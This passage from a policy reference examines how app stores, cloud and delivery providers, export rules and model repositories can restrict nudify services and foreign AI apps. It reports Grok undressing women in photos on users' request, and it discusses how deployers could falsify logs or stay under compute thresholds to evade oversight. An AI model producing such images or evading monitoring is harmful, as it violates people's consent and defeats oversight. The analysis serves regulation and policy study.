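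Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report, says that teen accounts with parental controls could download 24 nudify apps from Apple's store and 51 from Google's. Neither store asked the parent to approve any of them. Both stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings. One face-swapping app was rated for ages four and up, although it had shown the researchers an advertisement with a sex act. The researchers bought a subscription to that app from a child's account, and the linked parent received no alert.

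By the estimates of the analytics firm AppMagic, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals cover each app's whole business, including everyone who used it to brighten a holiday photograph. They are not estimates of how often people made nude images or what they paid for them. The group's two figures from 2026 are far apart for this reason:

| Report | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Average revenue per app |
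|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | about 38 | 483 million | $122 million | about $3 million |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | about $29 million |

The April totals come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, and Gangwar gives the number of apps. Nudify use almost certainly did not grow elevenfold in six months. The October searches led to much larger apps, probably including some well-known photo editors. Apple said some of the apps were mainstream editing tools that could not make nudes or deepfakes. The group's count also included apps that put women in bikinis or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

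Some campaigners have overstated the revenue figure further, as Sherman (2026) does in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* by treating the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made. If it is what customers paid, a 30 percent commission would be at most $1.2 billion, and an unknown but possibly small part of that would relate to nudity.

Apple removed 25 of the apps during the research and Google removed six, but the removed apps still worked on the test phones. In Pennsylvania, a girl's classmate used an editing app to make sexual videos of her. Her mother had installed the app herself, and after it disappeared from the App Store, the mother's copy still worked and she was still being charged for the subscription. Apple could have cancelled such subscriptions without accessing anyone's phone.

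### Why the stores had looked cleaner in June

A few months before that test, the stores seemed to be improving. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both in March 2026 using terms that people commonly use to promote nudify apps, and found many. It repeated the searches in June and found none. The institute concluded that both companies had acted against apps explicitly marketed for undressing people, but warned that ordinary editing and face-swapping apps could do the same and would be harder to find by keyword.

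The change probably came in the spring. In mid-April, searches for "nudify" and "undress" still led to such apps, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). The Tech Transparency Project reported at the time that the stores also suggested searches that turned up more of them.

The June and October findings are compatible because the two groups used different search terms. By October the explicit terms returned nothing in either store, as the institute had found, but "face swap" and "AI video generator" still led to apps that would undress a person in a photograph. A blocked search returns nothing whether or not the store has removed the apps, so the institute's result shows that the apps had become harder to find under those terms, but not how many were gone from the stores.

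The change was still useful because it may deter casual users, but it does nothing to stop a teenager who installs a face-swapping app for fun and then discovers its other uses.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. The remaining 30 apparently produced none, which suggests that developers can offer face-swapping without allowing nonconsensual nudes. An app store could reasonably require face-swapping apps to block these images, and could check by uploading a few test pictures, as the researchers did.

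### Pressure on Apple and Google in 2026

Public pressure on Apple's and Google's app stores began with Grok, which neither company removed. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside the social network X. Around the new year, many users replied to women's photographs on X by asking Grok to undress the women, and it often did. On January 9, 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. The same day, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, and on January 14 it added safeguards against undressing people.

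Those restrictions did more than removing the apps could have. Grok appears to have stopped producing the images, although people kept asking for them. The institute counted more than 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. If the stores had removed the apps and xAI had changed nothing, Grok would still have produced the images for anyone who used X in a browser or already had the app installed. The threat of removal may have helped persuade xAI, but regulators in several countries were also pressing the company at the time.

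Hundreds of millions of people use X for other things, so removing it would have been a drastic step. Apple and Google could still be criticized for enforcing their rules mainly against little-known developers. The Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), published on January 27, turned attention to those developers by identifying 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could make sexualized images of women. Both companies then removed most, but not all, of those apps.

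In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against* (Tate, 2026). The same office had sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, so the letters shifted its focus from operators to intermediaries. A cease-and-desist letter threatens a lawsuit but is not a legal order. Apple still removed several nudify apps within days, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026), though the removals covered only apps that others had already found.

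Apple changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the teenage accounts. Moon reported the new guidelines on October 17 in *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify* (2026). They explicitly prohibit nonconsensual intimate imagery, require developers to take steps in advance to prevent it, and tighten a ban on hidden or dormant features.

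Tsai, a Mac developer who writes about Apple, notes that Apple admitted its old rules already banned all this. He argues that review cannot stop an app that changes after approval, and that Apple can only punish the developer afterward. He is right about hidden features, because a clearer rule does not help a reviewer who sees only pets. The duty to prevent these images is more promising, because it applies to the maker of an ordinary face-swapping app who never meant it to undress anyone. WIRED's findings are not a fair test of the new rules, since most of the apps must have passed review before October.

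Stricter enforcement can also hurt lawful developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, wrote that since about mid-2026 reviewers had been closing developers' accounts for "manipulative or misleading" behavior without explaining what the developers had done. He describes a case in which the developer of an AI photo app received a notice that cited no specific app, version, date or screenshot. A developer whose account is closed loses every app they own. In Shoemaker's time, a separate fraud team made these decisions, so reviewers who were tired of a difficult developer did not also choose the punishment. He may not know about every check Apple now makes, but an honest developer can hardly appeal an accusation that gives no details. An operator with hundreds of disposable apps has much less to lose from the same notice.

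Democratic senators have since sent Apple, Google and other companies questions about nudify apps, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images from Grok in late November. Sherman, who works for the campaign group UltraViolet Action, wants state attorneys general to act against the app stores. The stores would probably invoke Section 230, which protects them from liability for other people's content, but that protection may be weaker for processing payments than for listing apps. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let customers of casino-style apps pursue claims against Apple and Google over their role in processing payments.

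Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers app stores, which it treats as "ancillary" to the services it regulates. A court can order a store to drop a particular app, but the store does not have the same duty as a social network to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

### Removing a foreign service: DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Unlike most nudify apps, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was neither small nor anonymous. Its free chatbot became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States in late January 2025, a week after the company released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled much more expensive American ones.

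Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on January 28, asking what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. By the next day the app was no longer available in Apple's or Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. People who already had the app could still open it, and the website still worked.

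South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on February 15. Here too, existing copies and the website continued to work, and the regulator could only advise people not to type personal information into them. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores on April 28.

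Most of the decline in DeepSeek's use came before the suspension. The Korean tracking service Mobile Index estimated that the app's daily users fell 60 percent, from about 190,000 on January 28 to about 75,000 a week later, 11 days before downloads stopped. News coverage of the privacy problems and the end of the initial excitement are more likely causes. The suspension must have cut the number of new app users to almost nothing, but it is unclear how many people who would have downloaded the app used the website instead.

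Neither country's measure affected the model itself. R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face under a license that let anyone use them, and Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own servers within days of its release making the news. This did not defeat a privacy regulator's purpose, because a copy running on an American company's server, or on a laptop in Milan, sends nothing to DeepSeek. But a government that objected to what the model could do would have gained very little from such a measure.

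The Korean case suggests that a store suspension works best as a bargaining tool. DeepSeek was a known company that wanted customers, and it could get back into the stores by changing specific practices. Italy had the same leverage in principle, but DeepSeek left rather than accept the Italian regulators' authority.

A regulator may also fail to persuade the store. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner used the European Union's Digital Services Act to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Act required the two companies to consider the report and make a decision, but not to agree with it.

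### Installing apps from elsewhere

The effect of a removal also depends on whether people can get the app elsewhere. Android phones have always let users download apps from a website or a rival store and install them after accepting some warnings. Most people never do this, but a service removed from Google Play can still offer its Android app to determined customers.

In most countries, the App Store is the only ordinary source of iPhone apps. The European Union forced Apple to allow other stores from March 2024, and Japan did so from December 2025. Apple still checks the apps in those stores for malware and fraud, but does not apply all its content rules. In February 2025 a pornography app reached European iPhones this way, and Apple objected but could do little to stop it. Harmful apps could reach users the same way, although Apple can still block any it finds dangerous or deceptive.

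The drawback of Apple's control is that a government can use it to stop a political app as easily as a nudify app. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after the U.S. Department of Justice demanded it. iPhone users in the United States who didn't already have the app then had nowhere else to get it.

Google is making Android somewhat more like the iPhone. It plans to require developers to verify their identity before people can install their apps on certified Android phones, which include nearly all those sold with Google's services. The requirement, announced in August 2025, covers apps from other stores and websites as well as Google Play. Google scheduled it to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to reach other countries from 2027. It justified the plan by saying it had found over 50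 times as much malware in apps from the open internet as in apps on Google Play.

Verification is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for software. A developer gives Google a legal name, an address and contact details, and may have to provide an official identity document. Google compares this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the luggage search. Verification does not examine what the app does, so it would not by itself reveal a hidden nudify tool. The Hong Kong company behind the network WIRED reported on might well have passed verification.

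Developer verification would make a ban harder to escape. Google could refuse every app from a verified developer, including copies on the developer's own website, and a banned operator would need a new company or a borrowed identity instead of a new email address. Replacing a banned app could then take days or weeks instead of minutes. Investigators would also have a name to start from, if Google gave it to them.

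F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free software, said the requirement would end it in its current form, since it cannot register other people's apps as its own or make their developers register. Some lawful developers, such as those who write tools for getting around censorship, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Google responded to critics with a simpler account for students and hobbyists and a slower procedure, with extra warnings, for experienced users who want to install unverified apps. Those concessions protect many legitimate projects but also let determined users install banned apps, although most customers of a nudify service would find it easier to use its website.

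## Cloud and content-delivery providers

An app removed from a store can keep working because its server is still running. The operator seldom owns that server and usually depends on two kinds of supplier, both often called "the host". One rents out the processors that run the model. The other stores the website or, as a content delivery network (CDN), passes its pages to visitors. For example, a nudify site might reach a visitor in Manchester through Cloudflare but generate the picture on a rented graphics card in another country.

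### What each supplier can see

A cloud provider can see who pays for its processors and how heavily they are used without opening customers' files, but it cannot tell from this information whether an image model is making a fake nude of a classmate or restoring a wedding photograph.

A CDN has no information about the chips, but it can recognize a nudify site much more easily. The domain name often shows what the site does, and any employee can open the public page and read what it offers. The CDN also has the address of the server behind the site, which it hides from everyone else. Investigators who get that address can ask the company that rents out the server who pays for it.

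| | Renting out processors | Hosting or delivering the website |
|---|---|---|
| Visible without reading customers' data | Payer, type and number of chips, hours, load, volume of traffic | Domain, public pages, number and location of visitors, address of the server behind the site |
| Not visible this way | What the model produces | Which model runs, and on what hardware |
| Time for a small image service to move | An hour or two, to copy the model to another machine | Minutes to copy the pages, and up to a day or two before every visitor reaches the new copy |
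| Time for a service that needs thousands of linked chips | Weeks or months, to find that much free capacity | Much the same as for a small service |

The times are rough and assume the operator has kept copies of everything. A nudify site can leave either supplier within a day or two. Only a large AI company would struggle to move, mainly because of its processors, so the best-developed proposals for regulating cloud companies are about large AI companies.

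### Four jobs for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies supplying processors for advanced AI should help governments regulate it, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. The paper gives these companies four roles.

| Role | What the company would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
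| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep information on customers and how much computing power they use | High, since companies already do this for billing |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and what kind of work they run | Likely for identity and for very large jobs, but not for the details of code or data |
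| Enforcer | Refuse, limit or end a customer's access | High for whole accounts, but not yet possible for a particular model |

The last two entries limit what the scheme could do about harmful services. A cloud company can close an account in seconds, but it can't block one forbidden model across all its machines without inspecting what customers have loaded onto them. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. It processes data in a sealed part of the chip and might let customers prove facts about their work without showing the provider anything else.

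The case for using cloud companies as control points is partly administrative, since there are far fewer of them than banks and each serves many AI developers. Rented computing power is also easier to control than chips that have been sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a government can't recall an exported chip or control its later use, but a cloud company can shut off access to a rented one at any time.

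A drawback is that some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or have invested in firms that do. Amazon and Google, for instance, both supply Anthropic with computing power and own part of it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company uses itself, so that it could not escape them by calling the work internal. Even then, a company may be slow to report a partner whose success it profits from.

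### A customer check from sign-up to cut-off

Banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules are the model for the scheme. When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Suppose that a company asks to rent 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Under a scheme combining the two papers' proposals, the check could go like this:

1. The customer gives its legal name, address, owners and means of payment, and says what the chips are for.
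2. The provider compares the answers with company registers and official documents. It also searches government lists, such as the American Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain technology.
3. Once the chips are running, the provider converts the hours on the customer's bill into an estimate of the total calculations, or operations, they have performed.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the provider compares the customer's use with its stated purpose. A company that said it was running a website would have to explain why all 2,000 chips had worked at full load for weeks.
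5. If the explanation is poor, or the customer fits a profile that the government considers high-risk, the provider reports it.
6. The provider can then stop one job, reduce the number of chips or close the account. It keeps the records for investigators.

The estimate in the third step is simple:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. The 2,000 chips would therefore perform about 8 × 10^17 operations per second and take about 145 days to reach 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that total poses systemic risk.

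A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form so that their figures can be added together. But competitors that share customer information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what they may share. A shell company in a third country could also pass the first two steps with genuine documents, and the provider might not know who was using the chips even though it had correctly identified the company it had a contract with.

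### The chips that Shenzhen University rented

American export controls have barred the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China since 2022. Shenzhen University nevertheless spent 200,000 yuan on an Amazon Web Services account to access servers with both chips for an unspecified project. The purchase appears in a March 2024 tender document, according to XM's *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*, which reproduces a Reuters report.

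The purchase was legal because export controls covered selling or transferring the chips, but not leasing them through the cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The university paid only about $28,000. At the time, Amazon charged roughly $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, so the money would have bought about 12 days on one.

Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries. A state-backed chip-design center said it had spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas Amazon account to use Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, which does not allow customers in China. The center needed no chips of its own because somebody else ran the model. Another organization, Zhejiang Lab, planned to buy from Amazon but later said it had not done so, according to Verdict.

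A know-your-customer (KYC) check would not have stopped Shenzhen University's purchase, because the university had apparently not hidden its identity and was not breaking a rule. The check would have given the American government a record of the purchase, but to prevent such purchases, the government needed a rule about who may rent computing power.

### American law before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

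Controlling the rental itself was legally harder. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies had built their compliance systems on a nearly 20-year-old understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that people could train AI models on advanced American chips through the cloud and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had no power to require a license.

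The Remote Access Security Act would supply that power by letting the government extend export controls to remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

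In June, two members of the House proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting suits providers that already want to help, but it would do little about a provider that earns a large share of its income from the suspected customer.

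### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The owner of a data center also needs a license if it begins serving such customers after buying the chips. Centers already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips.

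The rule controls the chips rather than their rental, which may make it easier to defend in court. It also gives the United States influence over companies it could not otherwise reach. A data center operator in Malaysia may have no American office, but it will probably want Nvidia's next chips. But the rule covers chips abroad, so it does not obviously stop a Chinese customer from renting chips inside the United States.

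Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work between two buildings.

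Shenzhen University's eight-chip machine would have used about 1 percent of that allowance. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of 760 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, but it could hold about 42 compressed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule is therefore a greater obstacle to training a leading model abroad than to serving one. Chinese labs may respond by training at home and serving customers from overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

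Online shops and social networks can still rent chips above the threshold for recommendation systems, which choose the products or posts to show. To apply this exemption, a data center has to know what its customer is using the chips for. Recommendation systems also run on large numbers of AI chips, so the data center may have to rely heavily on the customer's word.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. The figure may partly reflect the new country restrictions, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once companies have licenses. Still, the delays and cancellations suggest that data centers took the threat seriously. Commerce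 Department guidance from earlier in 2026 was much weaker. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it covered shipments to Chinese-owned companies outside China but did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

### Why serving a model is harder to recognize than training one

A large training run is hard to hide from the cloud provider that hosts it. Thousands of chips work on one job at a nearly constant load for weeks, exchanging huge amounts of data with each other and comparatively little with the outside world. Few other workloads follow this pattern, and the size of the bill alone would attract attention.

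Serving a model looks much more like ordinary business. Requests are separate, so an operator can spread them over many machines, countries and providers. The load rises and falls with the number of customers, as it does for an online shop or game. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably detect very large-scale serving, but they would know only that a model was answering requests. A model that writes malware can have the same pattern of use as one that writes advertisements.

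Nudify sites do not come close to using computing power on a very large scale. The 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey had more than 40 million visitors a month. If each visitor made two pictures and each picture took a graphics card ten seconds, the work would take 800 million seconds of card time a month. About 310 cards running without a break could do it, which is fewer than two per site. Both the number of pictures and the time per picture are guesses, and the number of pictures is probably too high. Busy hours would require more cards, and video many more, but every one of these sites would still fall below a threshold designed for leading AI developers.

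Identity checks are also harder to apply to people who use a model than to those who train one. Ansari contrasts the few identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs with the vast number of small requests that reach a model, many of them sent by other programs. A provider could check each account holder once, but an account holder may pass on requests from thousands of people whom the provider has not checked.

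Powerful models can also stay below training thresholds. Ansari cites research on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after training, and using more computing power for each answer. The last needs no extra training, so a government that monitors only training could overlook a service whose abilities come largely from how the operator runs it.

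### What Ansari's ratings measure

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern models while they are in use, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Each gets a rating for readiness:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology |
| 2 | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion |
| 3 | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years |
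| 4 | The idea exists only in academic work |

Fifteen of the 20 received the top rating, but the rating concerns the technology a control depends on, not whether a regulator could rely on the control. For example, a provider that counts each customer's requests for billing has the basis for monitoring use. A regulator would still need to know that the count was accurate, that the customer had only one account, and that the provider would hand over the figures.

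The ratings also depend on one person's reading of documents from four companies. A second researcher independently rated seven of the 20 controls, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more pessimistically. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but the score falls to 0.53 with a method that treats all disagreements as equally serious. Neither score is very precise, because both are based on only seven controls.

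Ansari then considers four adversaries who might try to defeat each control: the model's developer, the company that runs it (the "deployer"), an ordinary user, and somebody who modifies the model. Each can have low, medium or high capability. The controls work only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

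A deployer controls the systems that produce evidence about its service, so it can alter the logs or report that it is running an approved model when it is running another. An anonymous nudify operator has far fewer resources than a state, but it has no wish to cooperate either. Someone who modifies an open-weight model can also remove the safeguards inside it, but controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's power to close the account, can survive. The cloud company is therefore one of the few parties that can act against an uncooperative operator, if it can recognize the service.

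### The companies in front of nudify sites

The companies that deliver nudify sites' pages have much less trouble recognizing them. Amazon or Cloudflare served 73 percent of the sites in Lakatos's July 2025 audit for Indicator, and Cloudflare or Vercel served 73 percent of the sites on a different list in the institute's 2026 survey.

The institute's figures for Cloudflare and Vercel describe how the sites' pages reach visitors, but not where the sites generate their images. If Cloudflare dropped all its nudify sites, the graphics cards that generate the images would be unaffected.

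The 73 percent share also doesn't show that the sites need these particular companies. Cloudflare and Vercel both have free plans and are easy to set up, which is enough to explain their popularity with nudify operators and everyone else. Many competitors offer similar services. The model from earlier in this reference illustrates how little a single refusal would disrupt a site. If an operator needs one day to replace its CDN and loses each new one after 30 days, visitors can reach the site 97 percent of the time. To reduce that to 25 percent, each replacement would have to drop the site within about eight hours of taking it on.

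A provider's refusal to serve a site disrupts it far more when the replacements refuse too. In August 2019 Cloudflare stopped serving the message board 8chan, where a gunman had posted before killing people in El Paso. The board quickly found another provider, but that provider rented its servers from Voxility, which cut off service as well. The board stayed off the ordinary web until November, when it returned under a new name. Few suppliers wanted 8chan because it was notorious by then, but a little-known nudify site can present itself to the next CDN as a photo editor.

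Publicity seems to have had little effect on nudify sites' suppliers or audiences. Eight months after Lakatos published the audit, Cloudflare still provided services to 104 of the 181 sites the institute studied, although it may have dropped some sites and picked up others in between. Lakatos had found an average of 18.5 million visitors a month across 85 sites, or about 218,000 per site. The institute found 40 million across 181 sites, or about 221,000 per site. The match is partly luck, because the two studies chose their sites differently and may not have counted visitors in the same way, but there is no sign here that exposure drove visitors away.

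Cloudflare and Vercel may be more useful for finding operators than for stopping them. A CDN can give investigators the address of the server behind a site, the account holder's payment details, and a list of other domains on the same account. That list could help confirm the institute's suspicion that at least 12 groups of domains have common owners.

### The objection from privacy

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud companies would create records about lawful customers as well as suspicious ones. In the United States, these records might have little constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they give to a bank. It made an exception for detailed phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but courts have not settled whether that reasoning would protect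 a history of somebody's computing. Identity checks would also make it harder for a journalist or a dissident to rent a server anonymously.

Monitoring how people use a model is more intrusive than monitoring how a company trains one. A training record might show that a firm used 10,000 chips in March, while a log of requests can contain questions about an illness, a divorce or a political meeting. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to governing computing power, and argues that these obstacles are greater for requests than for training runs. The law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

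Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of government overreach and say some of the measures proposed at the time may have been too broad. They reply mainly that the scheme would cover only the few corporations able to build or run the most advanced models. Providers already hold most of the information for billing, and could keep it to themselves unless they found a violation or received a lawful demand. Data protection law is also less strict about data on companies than data on people.

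This is a good defense of a scheme with a high threshold, but one that would be useless against nudify sites. To catch a service that runs on two graphics cards, a government would have to require checks on nearly everyone who rents a card, including students and people who play games over the internet. Almost none of them would be running an abusive service, and an operator could still rent from a country without the rule.

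A high threshold may also cover more people over time even if it never changes. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s. The figure stayed the same for half a century, so inflation pushed more ordinary transactions above it. A fixed limit on computing power would likewise cover more customers as chips get faster and cheaper. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold regularly to account for more efficient training and changes in society. More efficient training could justify lowering it, which would bring in still more customers.

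## Model repositories

A nudify service too small to meet any computing-power threshold still needs a model, and its operator can usually download one free from a repository. Regulators can reach the two best-known repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, because both are American companies with investors, staff and many lawful users. It is much harder for either company to recognize a harmful model, or to stop it from being uploaded again after removing it.

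### What a repository adds to a file

A model repository does more than store files. People can search it for models by task, size or popularity. Each model has a page, called a model card, where the uploader can describe what the model does and how to use it. The repository keeps old versions, so a company can keep using the one it tested. Many pages also have a demonstration that lets visitors try the model in a browser without downloading anything.

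For a beginner, the hardest part of running a model on a home computer is preparing it. Developers usually publish weights in a format meant for data center software. llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models on ordinary machines, needs them in GGUF, a format that also includes the information the program needs to interpret them. A script converts the weights, and a further step compresses them. Going from two bytes per parameter to half a byte shrinks a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits in the memory of most laptops. Most users never do any of this, because other people upload converted copies to Hugging Face, and llama.cpp can download and run them directly.

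*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* examined who does this work, using 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The companies that release models do very little of it. Among the 69 model families with at least five changes, the typical developer had contributed nothing to the code that runs its own model. llama.cpp's core team and people with no known employer did most of the work. Hugging Face hired the core team in February 2026, so it now hosts the models and employs the software's main maintainers. Its staff had already added the conversion script and the feature that loads models directly from its site.

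The study concludes that Hugging Face is close to being an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for a place everyone has to go through. That seems right for beginners, although the study counts contributions to the code and does not measure how many people get their models elsewhere. Ollama, another program for running models, offers an alternative in its own registry of ready-to-use files, though it also depends on llama.cpp. The llama.cpp license allows anyone to copy the code and develop it separately.

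A country can manage without Hugging Face. China bans the site, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* notes, and Chinese users can turn to ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba. Yet llama.cpp supports 36 model designs from Chinese companies, about twice as many as from the large American ones. If Hugging Face removes a model, an expert can usually find it elsewhere, but a beginner loses the search result, the instructions and the converted file all at once.

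llama.cpp matters much less for pictures, which people usually make with other software. In that field Civitai is the main source. Wang and colleagues searched eight repositories for image models that their makers advertised for uses that major sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. They found 23,947, of which 10,678 were on Civitai and only 621 came up in searches of Hugging Face.

### How a removal works

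Hugging Face started without any public rules. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its first terms of service, from May 2021, said very little about moderation. The company wrote fuller rules after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an anonymous forum.

Suppose a woman learns that someone has published a model of her face. A removal would go roughly like this:

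1. She reports the model's page to the repository.
2. A moderator decides whether the model breaks the rules. The weights are only numbers, so the moderator has to rely on the description and sample images or run the model.
3. The repository deletes the page and the file.
4. Somebody who downloaded the file earlier uploads it again, perhaps under another name.
5. An archive site lists the new copy, so that people who want the model can find it.

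The first two steps depend heavily on what the uploader writes. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files to 942 collections on Hugging Face. About 80 percent of them had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies largely on reports from users, and few users will report a file if nothing on the page shows what it does.

Moderators can also be inconsistent. 404 Media found that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. One of the company's founders said the Xi models broke its rule against impersonation without consent, but that rule would seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

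The repository could do more about the fourth step. Civitai computes a hash for every model, a short code that identifies the file. If Hugging Face compared the hashes of new uploads with those of models Civitai had banned, it could refuse exact copies automatically. Wang and colleagues recommend that repositories share hashes for this purpose. Even a small change to a file produces a different hash, so this would not stop a determined uploader. It should work better against people who archive thousands of files at a time, because they want exact copies and also use the hashes to look models up.

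Two studies of the same archive site report very different shares of removed models. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had already banned 997, or 12 percent, of the archive's 8,318 harmful models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied an anonymous forum where people ask others to make fake sexual images. Nearly all the sexual models that members shared came through the archive, and 63 percent of those had been deleted from their original site at least once. The second figure is probably higher because forum members have most reason to use an archive when they can't get a model from its original page.

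Wang and colleagues also report that 41 percent of the harmful models they found were copies from another site. That figure includes the archive, which consists entirely of copies. Without the archive, the share falls to about 9 percent, so most repositories are not copying each other's harmful models on a large scale.

The archive is mainly an index, and its files are stored chiefly on Hugging Face, a company that governments can reach. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could break thousands of the archive's links by closing those accounts, though the owners could upload the files again elsewhere.

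### Small files that reproduce one person's face

Most models of a particular person are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adjust a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion.

An image model contains many large tables of numbers, or matrices. Retraining the model in the usual way would change every number. A LoRA leaves an original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

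new W = W + BA.

Suppose W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which contains 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, together they contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Training is therefore fast and the resulting file is small. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people can make a LoRA of someone from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes, using a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

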